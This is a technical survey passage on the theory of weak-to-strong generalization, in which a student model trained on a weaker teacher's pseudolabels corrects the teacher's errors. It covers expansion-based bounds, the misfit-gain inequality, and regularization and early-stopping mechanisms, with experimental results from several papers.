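Testing expansion requires access to the whole distribution, which no collection of photographs provides. Wei and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, an image generator that can produce unlimited images from a chosen class. They trained a classifier on 1,000 generated images from each of ten broad classes, such as dogs, boats and fruit. The classifier mislabelled 6.26% of new images.

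For 200 other images per class, they searched the generator's outputs for a similar picture that the classifier got wrong. They found one within a fixed distance for 20% of the images, and the pairs looked very alike. The mislabelled set thus had a neighbourhood about 3.2 times its size. This is just above the factor of 3 that the theorem requires, but the definition also covers every smaller part of the mislabelled set, and the search did not test those parts.

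They then used the classifier as the teacher for 10,000 new images per class and trained a student with a penalty for inconsistency. The error rate fell from 6.26% to 4.31%. Not counting pictures almost identical to the starting image, the student also corrected 67% of the mislabelled pictures that the search had found. It corrected them more often when they were closer to the starting image.

The theory predicts that pattern, but there is another possible explanation. If a small change makes the classifier fail, the image probably lies near the decision boundary, where any retraining can easily change its label. A student trained without the penalty would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

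Another set of experiments did make that comparison. The teachers learned from labelled images of one kind and produced pseudolabels for images of another. Wei and colleagues then added the parts of their objective one at a time. The table shows accuracy on three of the six tasks.

| Training | Plain digits to digits on coloured backgrounds | Plain digits to house numbers | STL-10 to CIFAR-10 photographs |
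|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 57.3% | 35.8% | 58.7% |
| Pseudolabels only | 60.7% | 38.3% | 62.0% |
| With a consistency penalty | 79.8% | 41.7% | 62.3% |
| With a larger robust margin as well | 81.4% | 42.5% | 63.9% |
| Also ignoring the pseudolabels that fit worst | 93.8% | 46.8% | 67.0% |

The consistency penalty improved accuracy on all six tasks, by 0.3 to 19 points. However, students trained with consistency and entropy penalties but no pseudolabels did worse than the teacher on five of the six tasks.

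All three teachers in the table were wrong more than a third of the time, so the theorem did not apply to them, but their students still improved. Its conditions are sufficient for a gain but evidently not necessary. The accuracies are somewhat inflated, because Wei and colleagues reported the highest accuracy each student reached on labelled validation images at any point during training. Most also come from a single run.

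### Spreading labels to new kinds of example

In Wei and colleagues' theorem, the bound on the student's error is proportional to the teacher's error. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) removes that dependence by making consistency a strict requirement. The student is the classifier that disagrees least with the teacher among all those with a consistency loss of at most μ.

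They studied *subpopulation shift*, in which the same classes contain different mixtures of examples in training (the source data) and in use (the target data). In one of their examples, the source vehicles are half cars and half motorcycles, while 90% of the target vehicles are motorcycles. A subpopulation can also look different in the two datasets. The teacher may be wrong about every target example, as long as it gives the correct label more often than any other in each source subpopulation, by a margin of at least γ.

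Expansion then has to hold within each subpopulation, with its source and target examples taken together, for sets of up to half of it. Any factor c above 1 is enough. If no subpopulation is more than ρ times as common in the target data as in the source data, the student's error rate on the target is at most

max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} × 8ρμ/γ

The teacher's error rate doesn't appear in this result. A consistent student has to give almost every member of a well-connected subpopulation the same label, so the teacher only determines which label that is. This resembles taking a majority vote within each cluster, except that the student never has to identify the clusters.

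When source and target are the same, the 8 becomes a 4 and ρ is 1. In a two-class task where the teacher is wrong on 40% of every subpopulation, γ is 0.2. With μ = 0.001 and c of at least 2, the student's error rate is then at most 6%. If the teacher is wrong on 10% of every subpopulation, the bound is 1.5%, compared with 5.25% from Wei and colleagues' theorem at c = 5. The stronger result requires expansion to hold for much larger sets and the student to meet the consistency limit exactly. The bound also depends heavily on μ, and the 6% becomes 60% at μ = 0.01.

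Cai and colleagues tested the approach on two sets of photographs, source and target, that showed different kinds of object from the same broad classes. A network trained only on the source labels labelled 56.7% of target images correctly. Adding FixMatch, which trains a network to give weakly and strongly altered versions of an image the same label, raised this to 72.6%. Two methods designed to make the source and target features similar reached 61.0% and 64.0%. All the networks started from features learned on unlabelled images, and this pretraining may have placed related objects close together before any labels spread.

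### Where the argument fails

Neighbours cannot correct an error that fills a whole region. Suppose that 20% of cat photographs show hairless cats, which have no neighbours among the other cats. If the teacher labels all the hairless cats as dogs, the student can do the same without contradicting any correctly labelled neighbour. Consistency can even add errors, just as a majority vote within a cluster can. If the teacher labels only 60% of the hairless cats as dogs, a consistent student must still give the whole group one label, and it may label them all as dogs because that matches most of the pseudolabels.

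Neighbours from different classes cause the opposite problem, because labels spread too far. If the permitted alterations of handwritten digits include turning them upside down, nearly every 6 is a neighbour of some 9. With all digits equally common, μ is about 20%, and at c = 5 the μ term alone allows an error rate of 50%. Whoever designs the alterations has to know which ones preserve the label, and that knowledge is a form of supervision, even though nobody labels individual examples.

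The consistency loss is also strict, because it counts an input as inconsistent if any point in B(x) receives a different label, however unusual that point is. An adversary can often mislead an image classifier with tiny changes to the image. If such a change existed for every input, R(G) would be 1 and the bound would exceed 100%, even for a student that labelled every ordinary photograph correctly. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, observe that students outperform their teachers without training against such changes, and they prove guarantees for students that need only give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours.

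Finally, the alterations used in practice may not connect enough inputs. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, raise this objection to similar theories of contrastive learning. In their example, each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label depends only on the first few. An alteration shrinks the remaining numbers towards zero by a random factor. This changes only what is irrelevant to the label, but the signs still identify the original input, so no two inputs share an altered version. A linear network trained this way learned features that predicted the label with 99.5% accuracy. A larger network fitted the contrastive objective better but reached only 74% or 90%, depending on how they trained it.

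An argument based on neighbours gives no guarantee for either network when the inputs do not overlap. The linear network succeeded because of the limits on what it could represent.

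## Teachers that label only some of the data, and tests on real data

Wei and colleagues' theorem assumes that the teacher labels every example. Many teachers that are easy to build label only the examples that contain certain clues and abstain on the rest. Yarowsky's seed words, for example, left 98% of the occurrences of "plant" unlabelled. The share of examples that a teacher labels is its *coverage*. In 2024, Lang and colleagues extended the expansion argument to teachers with low coverage and students built on pretrained models.

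They distinguish two effects, either of which can occur without the other. *Pseudolabel correction* means that the student is more accurate than the teacher on the examples the teacher labelled. *Coverage expansion* means that the student does well on the examples the teacher left unlabelled, even though it was not trained on them.

### Two students of the same rule

The running example uses film reviews from the website IMDb, half of them positive and half negative. The teacher labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise abstains. This rule labels only 6% of reviews. It is less accurate on positive reviews than on negative ones, because a positive review might praise a film with a horrible villain.

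Lang and colleagues trained two linear classifiers on the rule's labels. One took as input a *bag of words*, which records the words in a review but not their order. The other used the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The table shows accuracy on test reviews, averaged over five training runs for the SentenceBERT student.

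| Reviews | Teacher | Bag-of-words student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Positive, labelled by the rule | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Negative, not labelled | – | 100% | 85.8% |
| Positive, not labelled | – | 0% | 74.9% |

A bag-of-words student can fit the pseudolabels perfectly by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word a weight of zero. The results are consistent with the student copying the teacher's rule in this way. The student was exactly as accurate as its teacher on the labelled reviews and called all the others negative, so its overall accuracy was about 50%. The same kind of classifier reached 84.9% when trained on true labels, so the word counts contained enough information to do much better.

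The SentenceBERT student reached about 82% overall, compared with 89.4% for the same classifier trained on true labels. Most of this success comes from coverage expansion. Pseudolabel correction is clear only for the negative reviews, because the two-point gain on the positive reviews is smaller than the 4.6-point standard deviation between runs.

### Why earlier bounds miss both effects

Fu and colleagues published a bound in 2020 for students trained on the output of labelling rules. If the teacher has the same coverage and the same error rate α on both classes, their bound on the student's error becomes

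(share labelled) × 4α(1 − α) + (share unlabelled)

If a teacher is wrong on 10% of the examples it labels, the first term allows the student an error rate of 36% on them. The term measures the average gap between the true class and the class probabilities implied by the teacher's label alone. If α is the teacher's error rate on the examples it labels, a positive label implies probabilities of 1 − α for the positive class and α for the negative. When the label is right, each probability is off by α, for a total of 2α. When it is wrong, the total is 2(1 − α). The average over right and wrong labels is 4α(1 − α). This calculation uses nothing else about the input, so the bound does not account for the student's use of the rest of the review. The second term counts every unlabelled example as an error, although random guessing would get half of them right.

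In 2016, Ratner and colleagues made a stronger assumption, that the true label is independent of the input once the teacher's label is known. The input would then contain no further evidence about the true label, so training a classifier on it could not help.

Wei and colleagues' theorem allows for a student correcting its teacher's mistakes, but only if the teacher mislabels less than a third of each class. If the teacher abstains on some examples, each abstention has to be counted as a mistake, so the teacher must label more than two thirds of the data. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the two-word rule, which labels 6%.

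### Correcting wrong labels

For the labelled examples of one class, let α be the teacher's error rate, which has to be below 1/2. Let D be the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and k the share of the teacher's errors that the student corrects. In a task with two labels,

student's error = D + α − 2αk

The student gets each corrected example right, but the sum D + α counts it twice, once as a disagreement and once as a teacher's error. Subtracting 2αk removes both counts. If nothing is known about k, the best guarantee is D + α, which is no better than the teacher's error rate. Expansion gives a lower bound on k.

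Lang and colleagues say that two sets A and B satisfy *(c, q)-expansion* if, whenever a set U contains more than a share q of B, its neighbours make up a share of A more than c times U's share of B. For pseudolabel correction, B contains the correctly labelled examples of a class and A contains the mislabelled ones. U contains the examples in B that the student labels correctly and whose neighbours it all gives the same label. The student is then also right on U's neighbours in A, because they get the same label as the examples in U and belong to the same class.

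Suppose that the teacher mislabels 10% of the class, c is 0.8, and the student is fully consistent and right on 95% of the correctly labelled examples. The student must then be right on at least 76% of the mislabelled examples (0.8 × 95%), so its error rate is at most 6.9% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 24%). The best possible value of c here is about 1, because c compares shares of two different sets. In Wei and colleagues' theorem, c compared a set with its own neighbourhood and had to exceed 3.

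The first theorem states the result in a simpler but looser form:

student's error ≤ [2α/(1 − 2α)] × (share of examples labelled inconsistently) + D + α(1 − 3c/2)

The first term comes from inconsistency, and it is zero if the student always gives neighbours the same label. The rest is D + α, minus 3cα/2 for the errors that expansion forces the student to correct. The theorem requires that q is below ¾(1 − 2α) and that the student is inconsistent or disagrees with the teacher on at most a fraction (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of examples. In the example, if the student disagrees with the teacher on 12.1% of the class, the formula gives 10.1%. A tighter version in the paper's appendix gives the 6.9% calculated above.

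The theorem accounts for the student's design by requiring expansion only for sets that some function in the student's hypothesis class produces. If the class contains an exact copy of the teacher, that copy gives different labels to a correctly labelled example and a mislabelled neighbour, so the correctly labelled examples on which it is consistent have no mislabelled neighbours. If these examples make up more than a share q, the expansion condition fails, and the theorem does not guarantee that the bag-of-words student will correct anything. A larger hypothesis class may reduce c in this way, but it may also reduce D, so the theorem does not settle whether a more flexible student will do better.

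### Being right where the teacher gave no label

The second theorem bounds the student's error rate e on the unlabelled examples of a class. It requires two kinds of expansion. The unlabelled examples that the student gets wrong must have enough neighbours among the correctly labelled ones. A consistent student makes the same mistake on those neighbours, and so disagrees with the teacher there. The unlabelled examples that the student gets right must have enough neighbours among the mislabelled ones, where a consistent student is right and again disagrees with the teacher. If both kinds of expansion hold with factor c,

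D ≥ c × [(1 − α)e + α(1 − e)]

Solving for e gives

e ≤ (D − cα) / [c(1 − 2α)]

With c = 1, this is Angluin and Laird's relation between disagreement and true error, and co-training with independent views is a special case. The full theorem uses the larger of q and the fraction, and adds (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) times the share of unlabelled examples on which the student is inconsistent. That share plus D must also be below c(1 − q − α).

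If α is 10%, c is 0.8 and a consistent student disagrees with the teacher on 12% of the labelled examples, the student's error rate on the unlabelled examples is at most 6.25%, provided that q is also at most 6.25%. If only the student's mistakes have the required neighbours, the bound weakens to D/[c(1 − α)], or 16.7%.

Coverage can affect both c and α, although it does not appear in the formula. A teacher that labels more examples gives the unlabelled ones more labelled neighbours, but the extra labels may be less accurate. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), which uses both bounds to explain its results, adds that labelled and unlabelled examples need to have similar distributions. A teacher that labels only unusually easy examples may have a low α and still provide little information about the rest.

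### Agreement with most neighbours

In the theorems above, a single neighbour with a different label makes an example inconsistent. Lang and colleagues relax this by counting an example as consistent if the student gives a different label to at most a share η of its neighbours. If the student labels a random example and a random neighbour of it differently with probability γ, at most a share γ/η of examples fail this test. With γ = 1% and η = 10%, at most 10% fail. Every example may therefore have neighbours that the student labels differently, as long as they are rare.

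In return, the data must satisfy a stricter condition. Suppose 95% of a group's links to its neighbours lead to a small core of near-duplicates and the other 5% lead to a wide variety of examples. The neighbourhood is large, but a student that may break 10% of the links can break every link to the varied examples. *Robust expansion* therefore measures the smallest set that still receives a share 1 − η of the group's links, weighting each link by how common its two examples are. Both theorems hold with this definition in place of ordinary expansion.

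Inconsistency can still raise the bounds substantially. If α is 10% and 10% of examples fail the test, the first bound rises by 2.5 percentage points and the second by 11.25.

### Estimating expansion from a sample

Estimating expansion is difficult because a sample of reviews may contain no neighbours. Lang and colleagues defined a review's neighbours as its paraphrases and generated them. To get an unlabelled neighbour, they blocked a paraphrase model from using the rule's two words. To get a correctly labelled neighbour of a mislabelled review, they then had OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrite a sentence of the paraphrase to include the right word. For example, if a negative review calls a film "an incredible burden", the paraphrase drops "incredible" and GPT-4 then changes the wording to "a horrible burden". They used a classifier trained on true labels to discard paraphrases that seemed to change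 the review's verdict.

For a given student, the estimate of expansion for pseudolabel correction is

(share of mislabelled reviews whose rewritten version the student gets right) / (share of correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right)

The theorem needs the lowest value of this ratio across all functions in the hypothesis class. Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough, in principle, to estimate it. The possible overestimate of expansion shrinks roughly as √(V/n), where n is the number of examples with generated neighbours and V is the VC dimension of the family of sets that have to expand.

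Finding the lowest ratio is hard because even 100 reviews have about 10³⁰ subsets. Checking all subsets for expansion is coNP-complete, so probably no efficient method exists. Nobody knows whether the check becomes efficient when it is restricted to sets that the student can produce. Lang and colleagues instead trained the student five times, each time on a random 80% of the labelled reviews, and took the lowest of the five ratios. This tends to overestimate expansion, because some untested function may have a lower ratio. Generating only one neighbour per review tends to underestimate it, because a review may have other neighbours in the set.

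### Measurements on film reviews

The table compares the tighter bound with the results for the SentenceBERT student on labelled reviews. The disagreement and the student's error are the highest values from the five runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Teacher's error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher | 0.12 | 0.29 |
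| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, the bound is below the teacher's error, and the student did correct some of the teacher's wrong labels. For positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error, and the student in the worst run was slightly less accurate than the teacher. Lang and colleagues conclude that the theory can distinguish the two cases. But a bound above the teacher's error means only that correction isn't guaranteed, not that it will fail, and the average student was two points more accurate than the teacher on the positive reviews.

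The close match for negative reviews is also less certain than it looks. The average accuracy of 95.5% implies an average error of 4.5%, which cannot be higher than the error of the worst run, so the two reported figures are not quite compatible. The calculated bounds also leave out the inconsistency term. With that term included, the bound for negative reviews would still be below the teacher's error unless the student was inconsistent on more than about a quarter of those reviews.

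Nobody has reported how often this student was inconsistent. This matters because the rewriting swaps the words that determined the training labels. A bag-of-words copy of the rule would classify every rewritten review correctly, since each now contains the correct word. Without a check for consistency, its estimated expansion would be a perfect 1, even though it corrects none of the rule's errors.

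On the unlabelled reviews, the bounds were 37% for negative reviews and 33% for positive ones, and the student's worst error rates were 16% and 29%. All four figures are better than random guessing. However, the bound for negative reviews is sensitive to the expansion of the student's mistakes on them. The expansion was only 0.16, and a value of 0.15 would raise the bound by about 12 percentage points, based on the published, rounded figures.

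Lang and colleagues also measured the kind of expansion that Wei and colleagues' argument uses, from the student's mistakes on mislabelled reviews to correctly labelled reviews. An adapted version of that argument requires this expansion to exceed α/(1 − α). For negative reviews it was 0.17, above the required 0.12, but for positive reviews it was 0.32, below the required 0.49. The older argument therefore gives no guarantee for positive reviews, at least when neighbours are paraphrases.

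All these estimates require true labels, both to separate correct from incorrect pseudolabels and to mark the student's answers. Anyone with those labels can measure the student's accuracy directly. The experiment therefore tests the explanation, but it does not give a way to forecast whether a student will outperform its teacher.

### A second test on cell nuclei

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training...*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated the same quantities for a different task, outlining cell nuclei in microscope images of rat brains. The teacher was the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose program for outlining objects, with simple rules to remove some of its errors. The student was a network designed to handle overlapping nuclei. To apply a theorem about classification, they counted each nucleus as right or wrong based on how well its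 predicted outline matched a hand-drawn one.

The teacher was wrong on 19% of nuclei and the student on 16% or 17% (the paper gives both figures). Expansion was 0.43, and the student disagreed with the teacher on 17% of nuclei and was inconsistent on 15%. These values gave a bound of 32% on the student's error. Bai and colleagues consider this reasonably close to the observed error, but it is well above the teacher's 19%, so the theorem did not predict the improvement. Adding the teacher's error to the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher gives a bound of 36% without any assumption about expansion.

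Their evidence for coverage expansion is that the student outperformed the teacher on 100 image tiles outside the training data. The teacher could outline nuclei in those tiles too, so this is ordinary generalization to new images and does not test the second theorem. The student also received eight image channels, while the teacher received two. On a measure that combines detecting nuclei with outlining them accurately, the teacher scored 74.7%, a standard network with the same two channels scored 76.0%, and the full student scored 76.7%, so the extra channels cannot explain the whole gain.

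The direct evidence for the theorems comes mainly from one two-word rule, one collection of reviews and one kind of student. Only the labelled negative reviews gave a bound below the teacher's error, and that bound omitted inconsistency. The two effects, pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion, may be much more common. In *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision*, Jukić and Šnajder (2024) used a language model with labelled examples in its prompt as the teacher, and trained a student to give the same answers without those examples. The student often outperformed its teacher, which they attribute to both effects. *COSMOS* (2026), a method for training models across separate devices that share only pseudolabels, assumes expansion and consistency to prove its guarantees.

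## Errors that the student cannot represent or has not had time to learn

A student can also avoid a labeller's error because no function in its hypothesis class reproduces the error, or because training ends before the student has learned it. Neither case requires clusters or correctly labelled neighbours. The theory is simplest for *regression*, where the labels are numbers, such as temperatures, rather than classes.

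### The geometry of a restricted student

Let f be the true function, t the teacher and s the student. For any two functions g and h, let ‖g − h‖² be the average of (g(x) − h(x))² over all inputs. The teacher's *risk* is ‖t − f‖², and the student's is ‖s − f‖². The *misfit* is ‖s − t‖², the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the labels it learned from.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

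student's risk ≤ teacher's risk − misfit

The theorem allows any function as the teacher, but the student has to be the function in its class with the lowest misfit, and the class has to contain the true function. The class must also be *convex*, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. Linear functions of a fixed set of features form a convex class, so the theorem covers the common practice of freezing a pretrained network and training only its last layer.

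Functions can be pictured as points in space, and the student's class as a flat plane through the true function. The teacher's error is the arrow from the true function to the teacher. Suppose the part of this arrow within the plane has length 1 and the part perpendicular to it has length 3. The teacher's risk is the arrow's squared length, which by Pythagoras' theorem is 1² + 3² = 10. The student is the point of the plane closest to the teacher, so its misfit is 9 and its risk is 1. If the two lengths are swapped, the teacher's risk is still 10, but the student's is 9. Two equally accurate teachers can therefore produce students with very different risks. In self-training the teacher already lies in the plane, so the misfit is zero and the student is a copy of the teacher.

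The proof takes a few lines. Writing ⟨g, h⟩ for the average of g(x)h(x),

‖t − f‖² = ‖t − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² + 2⟨t − s, s − f⟩

The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. By convexity, the class contains s + a(f − s) for every a between 0 and 1. None of these functions is closer to the teacher than s is, so

‖t − s − a(f − s)‖² ≥ ‖t − s‖²

Expanding the left side and dividing by a gives 2⟨t − s, s − f⟩ + a‖f − s‖² ≥ 0. The second term goes to zero as a does, which leaves the required inequality. If the class is a plane, ⟨t − s, s − f⟩ is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

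A large misfit is a good sign only if the student fits its labels as well as its model class allows. A badly trained student can disagree with its teacher even more and have higher risk.

### When the true function is out of reach too

In practice, the student's class rarely contains the true function. For a flat class, let p be the part of the teacher that lies outside the class and q the part of the true function that does. The student loses both parts, so

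student's gain = ‖p − q‖² − ‖q‖² = misfit − 2⟨p, q⟩

If p is unrelated to q, the gain still equals the misfit. But if the teacher is exactly right about the part the student cannot represent, p equals q and the student's risk is higher than the teacher's by the misfit. For general convex classes, Charikar and colleagues show that the gain falls short of the misfit by at most a term proportional to √ε, where ε is the lowest risk that any function in the class achieves. Training on n examples instead of the whole distribution adds terms to this bound that shrink as n^(−1/4).

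Their experiments produced both outcomes. They pretrained a two-layer network as the teacher and an eight-layer network as the student on ten artificial tasks, and then trained only the last layers on 100 new tasks. The student's gain over the teacher almost exactly equalled its misfit. When they swapped the two networks, the misfit almost exactly equalled the amount by which the student did worse than its teacher. When they cut the pretraining data from 2,000 examples on each of ten tasks to 250 on each of five, the smaller network learned better features than the larger one and became the stronger student.

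The gain matches the misfit less closely on real data. To predict how readily molecules dissolve in fats, Charikar and colleagues used eight small teachers and one larger pretrained student. The gain fell short of the misfit for all eight teachers, by between 0.04 and 0.17. The widest teacher's error minus the misfit was 0.90, but its student's error was 1.07.

### From numbers to probabilities

Classifiers usually learn by minimising *cross-entropy*, the average of −ln(probability that the model gives to the correct label). A related quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between two probabilities a and b of a positive label:

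KL(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the misfit inequality to all *Bregman divergences*. Each of these measures the gap between a convex function and its tangent, and both squared distance and KL divergence are examples. They satisfy a version of Pythagoras' theorem, which gives

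student's cross-entropy ≤ teacher's cross-entropy − average KL(student‖teacher)

The order of the two arguments matters. The theorem requires a student that minimises KL(student‖teacher), while ordinary training on the teacher's probabilities minimises KL(teacher‖student).

Suppose the student has to give every input in a group the same probability, and the true probability is 70% for all of them. The teacher predicts 90% on half of the group and 30% on the other half. The theorem's student averages the teacher's log-odds and predicts 66%. The average KL divergence from the truth is 0.246 for the teacher and 0.003 for the student, and the difference of 0.243 is exactly the misfit. A student trained in the ordinary way would predict 60%, with a divergence of 0.022. That is also a large improvement, but the theorem does not guarantee it. A lower cross-entropy also does not always mean fewer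 wrong labels.

Convexity is harder to satisfy here because a standard last layer turns a score into a probability through an S-shaped curve, and the average of two such curves is usually not another one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k such layers, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. In their experiments on text and images, the misfit predicted the gain well when k was about 100.

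In 2025, Xu and colleagues removed the convexity condition with a different argument. They consider many teachers, each trained on a different sample. Under squared loss, the teachers' average risk equals the risk of their mean prediction plus their average squared distance from that mean. A student that outputs the mean prediction therefore improves on the average teacher by that average squared distance, which is also the student's average misfit to the teachers. The gain depends on the student coming close to the mean instead of copying the teacher that labelled its data.

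### Retraining as a growing penalty

Limits on training can remove errors that the student is able to represent. The main example is *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the squared loss. Inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. In a direction with variance v, ridge regression keeps roughly a share

v/(v + c)

of the pattern in the labels, where c grows with the penalty. It keeps most of what lies in strong directions, where v is large, and removes most of what lies in weak ones. This helps when the true function lies mainly in strong directions and the errors lie partly in weak ones.

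*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses self-distillation, in which a model retrains on its own predictions for the same inputs. Each round multiplies the pattern along each direction by a factor of the form v/(v + c). With c = 1, a pattern with v = 4 keeps 80% of its size per round and one with v = 0.25 keeps 20%. After three rounds, 51% of the first and 0.8% of the second remain. A single round with a penalty large enough to leave 51% of the first would leave 6% of the second. Repeated rounds therefore remove more of the weak patterns than a single round that shrinks the strong ones by the same amount.

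The filter also gets stronger with each round. In Mobahi and colleagues' procedure, every round chooses the smoothest function whose average squared error on its training labels is at most a fixed tolerance. The predictions shrink each round, so the tolerance becomes larger relative to them and allows more smoothing. Eventually the labels are so small that a function equal to zero everywhere has an error within the tolerance, and the model collapses to it. In an example with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the fit first improved, then became too flat, and collapsed after four rounds. If the tolerance is zero, the model reproduces its labels in every round.

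Over more than ten rounds of self-distillation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, image classifiers' test accuracy similarly rose and then declined, while their accuracy on the original training labels kept falling. Mobahi and colleagues also trained networks without self-distillation, stopping them at the same training losses that the self-distilled networks had reached. The two groups differed in test accuracy, which supports the claim that self-distillation is not equivalent to fitting the training data more loosely.

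### A student with a larger penalty than its teacher

In Moniri and Hassani (2025), *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the teacher and student both use ridge regression, but the student labels new inputs with the teacher's predictions. The inputs vary equally in every direction, so the penalty cannot separate strong directions from weak ones. A student can still improve on its teacher if the teacher's penalty was too small. When the true weights have a total squared length of 1, the best penalty for the teacher is

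(noise variance) × (number of dimensions)/(number of labels)

With a penalty at or above this value, no student of this kind outperforms the teacher.

One of their simulations uses 500 dimensions, 2,000 labels and a noise variance of 1, which makes the best penalty for the teacher 0.25. A teacher with no penalty has a risk of 0.333, all of it from noise in its weights. If the student has unlimited pseudolabels, a penalty of λ divides all the teacher's weights by 1 + λ. At λ = 1/3, the student keeps 75% of each weight. This reduces the risk from noise to 0.188 and adds 0.063 for lost signal, for a total risk of 0.25. Once λ exceeds 1, the lost signal outweighs the noise removed and the student is worse than its teacher. A teacher with the best penalty would have a risk of 0.236, so tuning the teacher is slightly better than correcting it afterwards.

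When there are more pseudolabels than dimensions, any small enough penalty helps the student of an under-penalised teacher. When there are fewer, the student loses some of the signal even without a penalty. The useful penalties then lie between two positive limits, and for some teachers no penalty of any size helps.

A student can outperform even an optimally penalised teacher if its own penalty favours the right direction. Moniri and Hassani represent pretraining as one favoured direction in the student's weights, which may or may not match the true one. In their simulations, the student outperformed the best teacher over a range of penalties when the two directions matched well, but never when they matched poorly.

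### Stopping before the student has copied the errors

Gradient descent learns strong directions first. If the student starts from zero and has unlimited data, by time T it has learned a share

1 − e^(−vT)

of the teacher's pattern in a direction with variance v. Early stopping can therefore leave out errors that lie in weak directions.

Medvedev and colleagues showed in 2025 that early stopping is enough for a student to outperform its teacher in *random-feature* networks, which compute many fixed random functions of the input and train only the weights of their sum. Their teacher has few features but learns from unlimited correct labels, so all its errors come from its limited width. The student is much wider and could copy the teacher perfectly, so it can only do better if training stops before that point.

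A calculation in a similar setting shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the true function has a mean square of 1 and lies in directions with variance 1, and that the teacher's risk is 0.2. The teacher fits as well as its features allow, so its error is uncorrelated with its output. Its output is therefore 0.8 times the true function plus an unrelated part with a mean square of 0.16. Suppose also that this unrelated part lies in directions with variance 0.01.

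| Training time | True pattern learned from the teacher | Unrelated part learned | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.244 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 7% | 0.041 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.104 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0.200 |

At time 1, the student has learned so little that it is worse than its teacher. At time 7, its risk is about a fifth of the teacher's, and after that it gradually learns the teacher's errors. No stopping time brings the risk below 0.04, because the student cannot recover the fifth of the true function that is missing from the teacher's output. If the part of the teacher's output unrelated to the true function lay in the strong directions, the student would learn it as fast as the signal, and early stopping would not help.

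Pretraining gives another reason to stop early. Moniri and Hassani use the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes reasoning, a hard skill that transfers between tasks, and vocabulary, an easy skill specific to this one. In their model, the true function is the sum of an easy and a hard component. The teacher learns only the easy one, while the student already knows the hard one from pretraining. After one gradient step on the teacher's labels, the student's weights are aligned with both components. Much longer training could make the student forget the hard component, since the labels don't contain it. Moniri and Hassani prove the alignment but do not calculate the student's error.

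### Learning from nearly random labels

A student with suitable features can succeed even when the teacher is hardly better than chance. Wu and Sahai proved this in 2025 for a classification setting in which the student's features emphasise the relevant directions more than the teacher's do. Neither the teacher nor the student uses a penalty or early stopping, and the student fits all its pseudolabels exactly. Its success relies on *benign overfitting*, in which a model fits wrong labels through small adjustments in many weak directions, with little effect on its predictions for new inputs.

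A simplified calculation shows how a student can do well with such a poor teacher. Let the true label be the sign of a standard normal variable a, and let the teacher's label be the sign of 0.05a + 0.9987b, where b is an independent standard normal variable. The teacher is right 51.6% of the time. Suppose the student's features are 10a and b, and it sets each weight to the average of the feature times the pseudolabel, as in the earlier calculation for Gaussian clusters. Multiplying a by ten makes both the feature and its weight ten times larger, so the effect of a on the prediction grows a hundredfold. The student's prediction is then the sign of 5a + 0.9987b, which is right 93.7% of the time.

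The filter here is the student's scale for b, and the gain depends on how well that scale suits the task. If the student's features only double a, the student reaches 56% accuracy. If they enlarge b instead, the student does worse than its teacher. Wu and Sahai's model also has a second phase, in which the student's predictions are no better than random guesses.

### Too few pseudolabels to copy the teacher

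A small number of pseudolabels can act as a filter without any of these advantages. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression with no penalty or early stopping, where the teacher and student use the same features and training rule. When several sets of weights fit the labels exactly, the rule selects the smallest. If the student has at least as many pseudolabels as there are dimensions, only the teacher's weights fit, so the student copies the teacher. With fewer, it keeps only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the directions spanned by its inputs.

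If the inputs vary equally in every direction, this loss is rarely useful. With m pseudolabels in d dimensions, the student's average risk is

(m/d) × (teacher's risk) + (1 − m/d) × (risk of always predicting zero)

so the student improves only on teachers that are worse than a constant zero. But when the variances differ, the student's inputs point mostly along the strong directions, and it keeps more of the teacher's weights there. The gain depends on how the signal and the noise are distributed over the directions.

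Zeinalpour and Najafi set the variance of the i-th direction to i^(−α), so the variance falls off faster when α is larger. They calculated when the student outperforms the teacher and compared the results with 1,000 simulated runs. The simulations used 400 dimensions and a teacher trained on 200 noisy labels.

| α | Noise variance | Pseudolabels with which the student wins | Crossing points in simulations |
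|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | More than about 15 | 17 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | More than about 34 | 38 |
| 2.2 | 2 | Fewer than about 4, or more than about 28 | 3 and 29 |

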